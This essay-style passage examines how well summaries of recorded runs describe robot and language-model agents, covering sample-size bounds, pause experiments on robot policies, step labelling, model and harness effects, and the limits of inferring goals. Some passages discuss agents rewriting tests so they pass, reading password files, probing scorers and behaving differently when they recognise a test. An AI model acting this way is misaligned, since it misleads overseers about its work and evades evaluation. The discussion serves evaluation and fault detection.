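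In the user studies of clips and written summaries, participants' preferences and confidence were poor guides to what they had learned. How accurately people predict the agent's behaviour is a better guide, because a false account of its strategy shouldn't improve their predictions.

Readers can predict behaviour correctly and still have the wrong explanation for it. One reader may believe that the arm avoids the jug, and another that it copies its teacher's route. Both will predict correctly as long as the jug stays in its usual spot.

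### What a sample can show

Many of the most important claims are that something never happens. Suppose the kitchen arm drops no cups in 300 fresh runs. If p is the true rate of drops and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

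An arm that drops one cup in a hundred would get through 300 runs without a drop only 4.9% of the time. If an arm drops no cups in 300 fresh runs, the summary "The arm never drops cups" should therefore read "The arm dropped no cups in 300 runs, so it probably drops fewer than one in a hundred." An arm that handles 10,000 cups a year could still drop nearly a hundred of them.

It takes more runs to see everything an agent does than to rule out a single event. Cho and colleagues give a bound for their state machines. Suppose the full machine has r transitions and each occurs in at least a share p of all runs. The chance of missing any one of them in N runs is at most e^(−Np), so the chance of missing at least one of the r is at most r·e^(−Np). To keep this below δ, one needs

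N ≥ (1/p) · ln(r/δ)

For SWE-agent's 51 transitions, with δ at 5%, that is about 693 runs when p is 1% and about 69,300 when p is 0.01%. The table gives both calculations at 95% confidence.

| Share of runs with the event | Runs needed to rule out one such event | Runs needed to see all 51 transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 70 |
| 1% | 299 | 693 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,928 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 69,276 |

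The number of transitions has little effect on how many runs are needed. Doubling it to 102 adds only about 70 runs at the 1% rate. The rate of the rarest transition matters far more, and nobody knows it in advance.

The bound is also only for seeing each transition at least once. Cho and colleagues' construction usually deletes transitions that occurred only once, so a transition can appear in the 693 runs and still be missing from the finished diagram. By a similar calculation, a little over 900 runs are enough to see each transition at least twice.

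All these figures assume independent runs, which is often unrealistic. Identical runs of a deterministic policy count as only one. If 300 runs consist of 30 tasks repeated ten times, and failure depends mainly on the task, they give little more information than 30 independent runs. The highest failure rate compatible with the results is then close to 10%. Cho and colleagues found a milder effect in their data, where dependence between runs raised the number of runs needed by about 11% on average.

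### Changing the situation

No number of runs can distinguish two explanations that predict the same behaviour in all of them, as with the bowl that always stood beside the coffee cup. Someone has to create a situation in which the predictions differ. Zhang and An did this with robot policies that have to count in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026).

In one simulated task, a robot arm picks up a cube and places it on a target one to five times, as instructed, and then presses a button. In another, it carries a cube back and forth between two targets up to three times and then stops. The camera shows much the same scene before each repetition, so the policy needs a memory. The strongest available policy stores 32 frames, sampled evenly over the run so far, with a timestamp for each.

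The policy completed 47 of 50 episodes of the picking task and 44 of 50 of the swinging task. Because the demonstrations it learned from proceed at a steady pace, a policy could succeed either by counting repetitions or by tracking elapsed time. Anyone who watched these runs would write that it counts the repetitions and then stops. Zhang and An predicted the number of completed repetitions in the demonstrations from elapsed time alone, and were right 89% of the time for picking and 80% for swinging. The figure was 94% for picking demonstrations with exactly three repetitions, and 92% to 93% for similar recordings of real robots under human control.

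They then paused the robot for five seconds, twice per episode. A policy that counts repetitions should ignore the pauses, while one that relies on the clock should stop too early. In a control condition, they used the same pauses but kept them out of the robot's memory. They also tested changing only the time stamps, without pausing the robot. The table gives successes out of 50.

| What changed | Picking | Swinging |
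|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47 | 44 |
| Two five-second pauses | 16 | 10 |
| The same pauses, hidden from memory | 45 | 47 |
| Time stamps running 1.5 times as fast | 18 | 37 |
| Time stamps running at half speed | 24 | 20 |

With visible pauses, the robot stopped early in all 34 failures in the picking task and 36 of the 40 in the swinging task. No episode that required two or more repetitions succeeded. The hidden pauses did no harm, so the failures came from what the policy remembered rather than from the interruption. Fast time stamps made the robot stop early in the picking task, and slow ones mostly made it do extra repetitions. The effect of fast stamps on the swinging task was small enough to be due to chance.

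This is strong evidence that the policy doesn't simply count, but its use of time stamps isn't the whole explanation. Zhang and An trained another policy without any time stamps, and pauses still cut its successes from 42 to 21 in picking and from 47 to 14 in swinging. Its memory was still sampled evenly over time, so frames from the pauses took up some of the 32 places. An experimenter who had only altered the stamps would have concluded that pauses didn't affect this policy.

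Zhang and An also checked 850 ordinary runs and found that the arm never stayed still for more than two consecutive steps. By the calculation for events that were never observed, this is good evidence that the policy rarely pauses by itself, but it doesn't show what would happen if an operator or a safety system paused the arm.

Policies that look alike in ordinary runs can also respond very differently to the same change. One policy stores completed sub-goals as text, while another stores frames sampled by time. In ordinary runs, the text-based policy completed 46 of 50 picking episodes and the time-based policy completed 47. When the experimenters made the robot's wrist roll back and forth for five seconds at two points, the text-based policy completed 47 and the time-based policy completed 16. A summary of the ordinary runs might describe both policies in the same words.

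Explanations need testing on fresh runs as much as descriptions do. Zhang and An wanted to know whether the policy measured the length of a pause or treated the pauses as one extra repetition. They used two 15-second pauses and a criterion fixed in advance, based on when the robot pressed the button or stopped, but this couldn't separate the two explanations. They then looked at the number of completed repetitions, which could. In tasks that required at least three repetitions, 34 of 36 early stops came after at most one, as expected if the policy measured time. Because they had chosen this measure after seeing the data, they repeated the test on new episodes with the criterion fixed beforehand, and all 29 early stops fitted the same explanation.

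Two runs of the same condition differed by 8 successes out of 50, so Zhang and An treat differences of fewer than about ten episodes with caution. They ran all their interventions in simulation, most of them on one family of policies. Recordings of real robots show that a policy could use elapsed time as a shortcut there too, but nobody has yet paused a real robot in this way to see whether it loses count.

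## Limits for general-purpose agents

Most methods for summarising runs depend on some regularity that a language-model agent often lacks. The kitchen arm repeats one job with the same body and the same policy. A language-model agent may fix a program and plan a trip on the same day, and its developer may replace the model from one day to the next.

### Tasks and steps that don't repeat

Computing a typical run, a band around it or a set of prototypes requires many runs of the same task. In ordinary use, a general-purpose agent may get each request only once. Researchers can repeat a benchmark task many times, but the agent's habits on that task may not carry over to another.

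Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, looked at this in 9,191 attempts by six agents to fix faults in software. They trained a program to predict success from 12 features of a run, such as its length and the share of steps that edit files. They then used a standard method called SHAP to calculate how much each feature contributed to each prediction, so every run became a list of 12 contributions. Two runs are similar if the same features mattered in the same proportions:

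similarity = φᵢ · φⱼ / ( ‖φᵢ‖ ‖φⱼ‖ )

where φᵢ is the list for run i. With only two features, the lists (2, 1) and (4, 2) have a similarity of 1, and the lists (2, 1) and (−1, 2) have a similarity of 0. An agent's consistency is the average over pairs of its runs. The table leaves out GPT-4o, which had only four tasks with three or more attempts.

| Agent | Consistency across all its runs | Consistency on repeated attempts at one task |
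|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.833 | 0.807 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.766 | 0.564 |
| Llama 405B | 0.071 | 0.348 |
| Llama 70B | 0.065 | 0.305 |
| Llama 8B | 0.086 | 0.319 |

The Llama agents behaved more consistently across repeats of the same task than across different tasks, so a typical run from one task would be a poor guide to how they approach another.

The measure is less convincing. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the raw features instead of the contributions, all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the gap between Claude and Llama disappeared. The Llama agents also shared one harness, so the gap may not come from the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less consistent on repeated attempts at the same task than across tasks, although repeated attempts should, if anything, be more alike. Only 60 of its tasks had enough attempts to be included, and those tasks may have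 been unusual.

Even when two agents do the same task, their steps may not correspond. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 64,380 runs from 126 combinations of a model and a harness on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in Python software. They sorted these combinations into five types, whose median run lengths ranged from 10 to 44 turns.

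DTW would treat a 10-turn run and a 44-turn run as the same task done at different speeds, which is often wrong. In one simple harness, mini-swe-agent, weak models stopped early, while strong ones explored the software for more than 40 turns. The amount of work in a turn also varies. A single turn can run a script that does fifty things. In most harnesses a turn is one call to the model, but in Agentless, which follows a fixed series of stages, it is a whole stage, so Ma and colleagues avoid comparing turn counts between the two designs.

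Aligning runs by checkpoints partly avoids this problem if the task has recognisable intermediate results. Fixing a bug usually does, since the agent has to find the faulty code at some point, but a request such as "help me plan my week" may have none.

### One label for harmless and harmful acts

Many coding agents do nearly everything through one tool that runs commands on a computer, so labelling steps by tool name makes almost every step "run command". Ma and colleagues used finer labels, sorting actions into six classes using 184 patterns based on tool calls and command names. The acts in the table are invented, and the last column gives the class that Ma and colleagues assign to a program commonly used for each act.

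| What the agent does | Tool name | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the project's instructions | run command | exploration |
| Reads a file of passwords | run command | exploration |
| Corrects a faulty line of code | run command | modification |
| Rewrites a test so that it always passes | run command | modification |
| Looks at the project's history | run command | utility |
| Overwrites a colleague's changes | run command | utility |

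A state machine built from either set of labels can't distinguish the harmless act in each pair from the harmful one, so an agent could read the passwords in every run without changing the diagram or its fitness.

These classes are easy to assign. On 500 turns labelled by hand, the software agreed with people with a Cohen's kappa above 0.85. Zhao and colleagues used labels closer to what an agent is trying to do, such as planning and reflecting, and got a kappa of 0.30. The two tests used different samples, but the gap in kappa is plausible because recognising the name of a program is easier than judging what a step is for.

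Adding the file name to the label would separate the passwords from the instructions, but it would not help when the same command on the same file is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Deleting a folder is correct if the user asked for it and may do serious damage otherwise, so the label has to depend on the request as well as the command. A language model can use both to choose the label, but it may wrongly infer that the user gave permission.

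### The same signal in different agents

A label can be accurate and still lead readers to the wrong conclusion. Someone who sees that an agent makes many errors will probably assume that it is doing badly. Ma and colleagues tested assumptions of this kind by comparing successful and failed runs separately for each combination of model and harness. Their effect size can be read as

r = P(success has the lower value) − P(success has the higher value)

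for one successful and one failed run picked at random. If r is positive for the error rate, successful runs tend to have fewer errors. They calculated r for the 119 combinations with enough successes and failures. Combinations with no clear direction are missing from the counts.

| Signal | Lower value goes with success | Higher value goes with success | Average r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 111 | 4 | +0.320 |
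| Returning to earlier patterns of steps | 113 | 3 | +0.263 |
| Share of steps that explore | 61 | 44 | +0.018 |
| Share of steps that cause errors | 47 | 48 | +0.006 |
| Share of steps that run tests | 29 | 55 | −0.036 |

Fewer errors were associated with success in 47 combinations and with failure in 48. Even testing after an edit, which most programmers would recommend, was associated with success in 50 combinations and with failure in 33. Ma and colleagues suggest that errors in a long, careful workflow show that the agent is lost, while errors in a quick cycle of editing and testing show that it is persisting with a repair. This is plausible, but they don't test it directly.

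The split of 47 to 48 is weak evidence that the error rate's effect differs between combinations, because chance alone would produce a roughly even split if the error rate were unrelated to success in all of them. *I²*, the share of the variation between combinations that sampling noise can't explain, is better evidence. It is 69% for the error rate, so the effects do differ, and since their average is near zero, some must be positive and others negative.

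Those effects are probably small. Each combination had about 500 runs on average. If half of them succeeded, an I² of 69% implies a typical effect of roughly 0.08, so when a successful run is paired with a failed one, the successful run has fewer errors in 54% of pairs instead of 50%. For most of these agents, the error rate is therefore a weak sign of success or failure, rather than a strong sign whose direction changes.

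Shorter runs went with success almost everywhere, so the number of turns looks much more dependable, but those runs may be short because the tasks were easy. Banerjee and Raichura cite a 2026 study by Mehtiyev and Assunção that controlled for task difficulty and found that the link between long runs and failure largely reversed. A team that made its agent stop sooner because of this pattern could make the agent perform worse.

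Ma and colleagues also tested whether the harness or the model explains why a signal's effect differs between agents. For the number of turns, the harness accounted for 64% of the variation in r and the model family for 10%. However, with 43 harnesses, a statistical model can fit a lot of noise. When they shuffled the harness names at random, the names explained 33% of the variation on average and more than 45% in one shuffle out of twenty. For the error rate, the harness explained 35.5%, which is within the range expected by chance. The meaning of an error rate varies between agents, but these results don't show that the harness is the reason.

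### Model or harness?

Fujikawa and colleagues define an agent as a pair of a model and a harness, and either can change after someone has written the summary. The runs that Ma's group collected include mini-swe-agent versions from 0.0.0 to 1.17.2. Models from one company can differ greatly. On the planning scale of Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.1 is 2.65 standard deviations below the average model, and GPT-5.6 Sol is 0.86 above it. After a change of model, a summary that mainly describes the old model would need replacing, though one that mainly describes the harness might still be accurate.

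Two studies seem to disagree about whether a summary describes the model or the harness. Cho and colleagues studied runs of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tau2-bench, a test in which agents deal with customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. They built one state machine for each business, which fitted all four models perfectly, and they credit the harness more than the model for the structure. Zhao and colleagues, however, found stable differences between models after adjusting for the task and the harness.

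The perfect fit doesn't show that the four models behave alike, because a machine built from all their runs contains every transition that occurred at least twice, whichever model made it. Suppose one model always searches and then edits, while another always edits and then searches. They have no transitions in common, yet the joint machine fits both perfectly.

A better test is to build the machine from one model's runs and replay another model's runs on it. Average fitness was then 0.962 for the airline, 0.972 for the shop and 0.990 for the phone company. The models share most of their transitions, although nearly 4% of the airline steps had no matching transition in the other model's machine. Part of the overlap comes from the labels, because the states are mostly tool names and all four models had the same tools.

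Two models can also make the same transitions and still behave very differently, because fitness doesn't measure how often each transition occurs. For example, after editing a program, one model might usually test it and only occasionally submit it right away, while the other does the reverse.

| Next step after an edit | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 95% | 5% |
| Submit | 5% | 95% |

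Both models have the same two arrows, so a machine built from either model's runs gives both perfect fitness, even though B submits untested work nineteen times as often as A.

Both findings can be true. Cho and colleagues describe the four models as differing only in their transition probabilities. Zhao and colleagues found 31 behaviour features that passed all their tests, and 14 of these concern transitions, such as how often planning follows planning. Their labels also describe what an agent writes, which a harness constrains less than the agent's choice of tools.

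Neither study can show whether the model or the harness has more influence on an agent's behaviour. The tau2-bench comparison changes the model but keeps the tools and tasks the same, so it doesn't show the effect of changing the harness. Replaying runs from one dataset on a machine built from another gave a fitness of 0.00 to 0.51, but those datasets also differ in their tasks and tools.

Zhao and colleagues remove each harness's average effect before they compare models, so they can't compare the size of harness and model effects. For the features that passed, the model accounted for 10% to 36% of the remaining variation, so most of that variation was between runs of the same model. Their adjustment also assumes that a harness shifts every model by the same amount, which would be false if a harness made one model plan more and another plan less.

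The runs collected by Ma and colleagues come closer to separating the effects of model and harness, because three exact models each appear in six to eight harnesses and one harness appears with 33 models. Among combinations with similar kinds of runs, the harness accounted for more of the variation in behaviour than the model did in 44 of 63 comparisons. In long, exploratory runs, however, the model accounted for more in 12 of 18. Developers chose which combinations to submit, and the share of variation each factor accounts for depends on how varied the models and harnesses are. Adding one very unusual harness, for example, would make harnesses in general look more important.

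An experiment could settle whether the permitted transitions depend mainly on the harness or on the model, at least for a chosen set of each. For example, one could run four models in each of four harnesses on the same 50 tasks, five times each, which makes 4,000 runs. The steps would need labels that mean the same thing in every harness, because otherwise two harnesses with different names for the same tool would seem to have nothing in common. One would then build a state machine for each of the 16 combinations and replay on it runs from other models in the same harness and runs from the same model in other harnesses. If the machines fit the runs from other models better than the runs from other harnesses, the permitted transitions depend mainly on the harness.

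The same runs would show whether frequencies follow the same pattern. One could compare how much the chance of testing after an edit changes when only the model changes and when only the harness does. Plausibly, the harness mostly determines which steps are possible, and the model determines how often it takes them.

A harness also bundles instructions, tools and limits on the length of a run, so a further experiment would have to change these separately. It might not need to test every combination, because Fujikawa and colleagues found that when they added components to a harness, the effects on a model's behaviour approximately added up. How closely they did so depended on the component and the task.

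Until someone runs such an experiment, a summary should name the exact versions of the model and the harness, and a change to either is a reason to recheck the summary.

### When test runs differ from use

Fresh runs can show that a summary fits new examples of the same test, but not that it fits ordinary use when the test differs from ordinary use in a way that matters.

In the SWE-bench runs, the agents could see the tests that would decide whether they had succeeded. Ma and colleagues warn that agents may run fewer tests of their own as a result. A summary that describes an agent as rarely testing its work may therefore be accurate only when someone else has supplied the tests. Simulated tools can cause similar problems. If an agent's email search always works in a test, the runs don't show what the agent does when a search fails.

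The agent may also notice that it is in a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. An agent that recognises a test may still behave as it would in real use, but recordings made only in tests can't show whether it does.

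Some of an agent's behaviour in a test is a response to the test itself. For example, an agent in a cybersecurity test might spend much of each run trying to figure out how the scorer works. Most ordinary tasks have no scorer, so it would be hard to predict from a summary of those runs how the same agent would behave when working for a customer.

The most direct way to check whether an agent behaves the same in tests and in real use is to record some real use, label it the same way as the tests and compare how often each behaviour occurs. If an agent asks for permission before 98% of deletions in tests but 80% in real use, the requests may differ, or the agent may be more careful when it suspects a test. Copying some of the real requests into the test would help separate these explanations.

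### Why behaviour doesn't determine goals

People who read a recorded run often want to know what the agent was trying to do. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that we can't infer this from behaviour alone, even if we know what the agent would do in every possible situation.

They treat behaviour as the product of two unknowns, a reward R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns that reward into a policy π:

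π = p(R)

Suppose the kitchen arm always steers around the jug. It may want the jug to stay upright and choose the best action for that. It may instead want to knock the jug over and always choose the worst action for that. Or it may want nothing and follow a fixed rule. All three explanations give the same action in every situation:

π = p(R) = p⁻(−R) = p₀(0)

where p⁻ picks the worst action for any reward and p₀ ignores the reward.

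Moving the bowl could expose the robot that reached for the wrong spot, but no experiment on the arm's behaviour can distinguish between these explanations, because they always predict the same movements.

Simplicity is not enough to identify the right explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that perverse explanations are almost as simple as the simplest one that fits. The explanation in which the arm's goal is to break the jug and it always fails needs only two extra minus signs, and the one in which it follows a fixed rule needs no reward at all. Choosing between explanations takes an assumption about how rational the agent is, and that assumption has to come from somewhere other than the agent's behaviour.

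Asking the agent about itself is not a reliable way around this problem. Zhao and colleagues compared their behaviour factors with the models' answers to a personality questionnaire. Among factors that seemed to match a personality trait, the strongest correlation had a magnitude of only 0.20 and was in the wrong direction. Those factors describe working style rather than goals, but the result gives little reason to trust what models report about themselves.

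One reply is that a summary can be useful without naming goals. "The arm went around the jug in all 40 runs" helps a person predict the next run, whatever the arm's goal is. This reply seems right for situations like those already recorded. The three explanations of the arm's behaviour make the same predictions there, so a reader who only wants to know what will happen doesn't need to choose between them.

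A count of past behaviour is of little help in predicting what an agent will do in new situations. Suppose a coding agent has made every failing test pass in 100 runs. It may be aiming for a working program or only for passing tests. If the tests were thorough, both descriptions fit all 100 runs, but they lead to different predictions when a test is wrong. An agent aiming for a working program should point out the mistake, while one aiming only for passing tests should write whatever code satisfies the test.

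An experiment could distinguish between these two explanations, unlike the perverse explanations of the arm. Someone could plant a faulty test in each of 30 tasks and report, for example, that the agent satisfied it in 24 and questioned it in 6. That report would be more useful than saying the agent "wants to pass the tests", because it gives the reader a prediction and the evidence for it. It also leaves open how the agent would behave under other kinds of pressure.

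### Narrower uses that survive

Comparing two versions of an agent on a fixed set of tasks avoids several of these problems. The tasks repeat, their difficulty is the same for both versions, and the labels only have to mean the same thing before and after the update. If the share of edits followed by a test drops from 90% to 60%, the agent's behaviour has changed, even if its goals are unknown.

It helps to change only the model or only the harness, because if both change, the comparison can't show which one caused a difference in behaviour. If a language model assigns the labels, it also has to stay the same, because an update to it could look like a change in the agent. Signals such as the error rate have no fixed meaning, so someone still has to check whether the new behaviour gives better results.

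Finding recurring faults is also realistic, because it needs a recognisable sign of one fault instead of an account of everything the agent does. In the system Dar describes, a team that understands a fault writes a check for it, such as a text search or a yes-or-no question for a model. The check then runs on later recordings and flags any run where the fault returns. Dar's examples include an agent that skips a required tool and one that leaks a secret into a report.

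Such checks only find faults that someone has already noticed. Clusters can reveal new faults, but assigning every new step to the nearest existing cluster mislabels new kinds of behaviour as old ones. Dar warns that an outdated set of categories can distort new data as the agent's behaviour drifts. Listing the steps farthest from the centre of their cluster would give people a chance to notice new behaviour.

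A summary is perhaps most useful for deciding which runs a person should read. A mistake then wastes only some reading time, as long as the person judges the run itself rather than the summary. Good candidates include runs with rare transitions, runs far from every prototype, and runs in which the agent switches back and forth between the same two patterns of steps. Ma and colleagues found that this switching was associated with failure in 102 of the 110 combinations that showed a direction.

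The reader also needs some runs picked at random, because the sorting may miss whole kinds of fault. Suppose the software flags 50 of 1,000 runs, and a person reads those and a random 50 of the others. If 2 of the 50 unflagged runs contain a serious fault, the best estimate is that about 38 of the 950 unflagged runs do, although with a sample this small the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 130.
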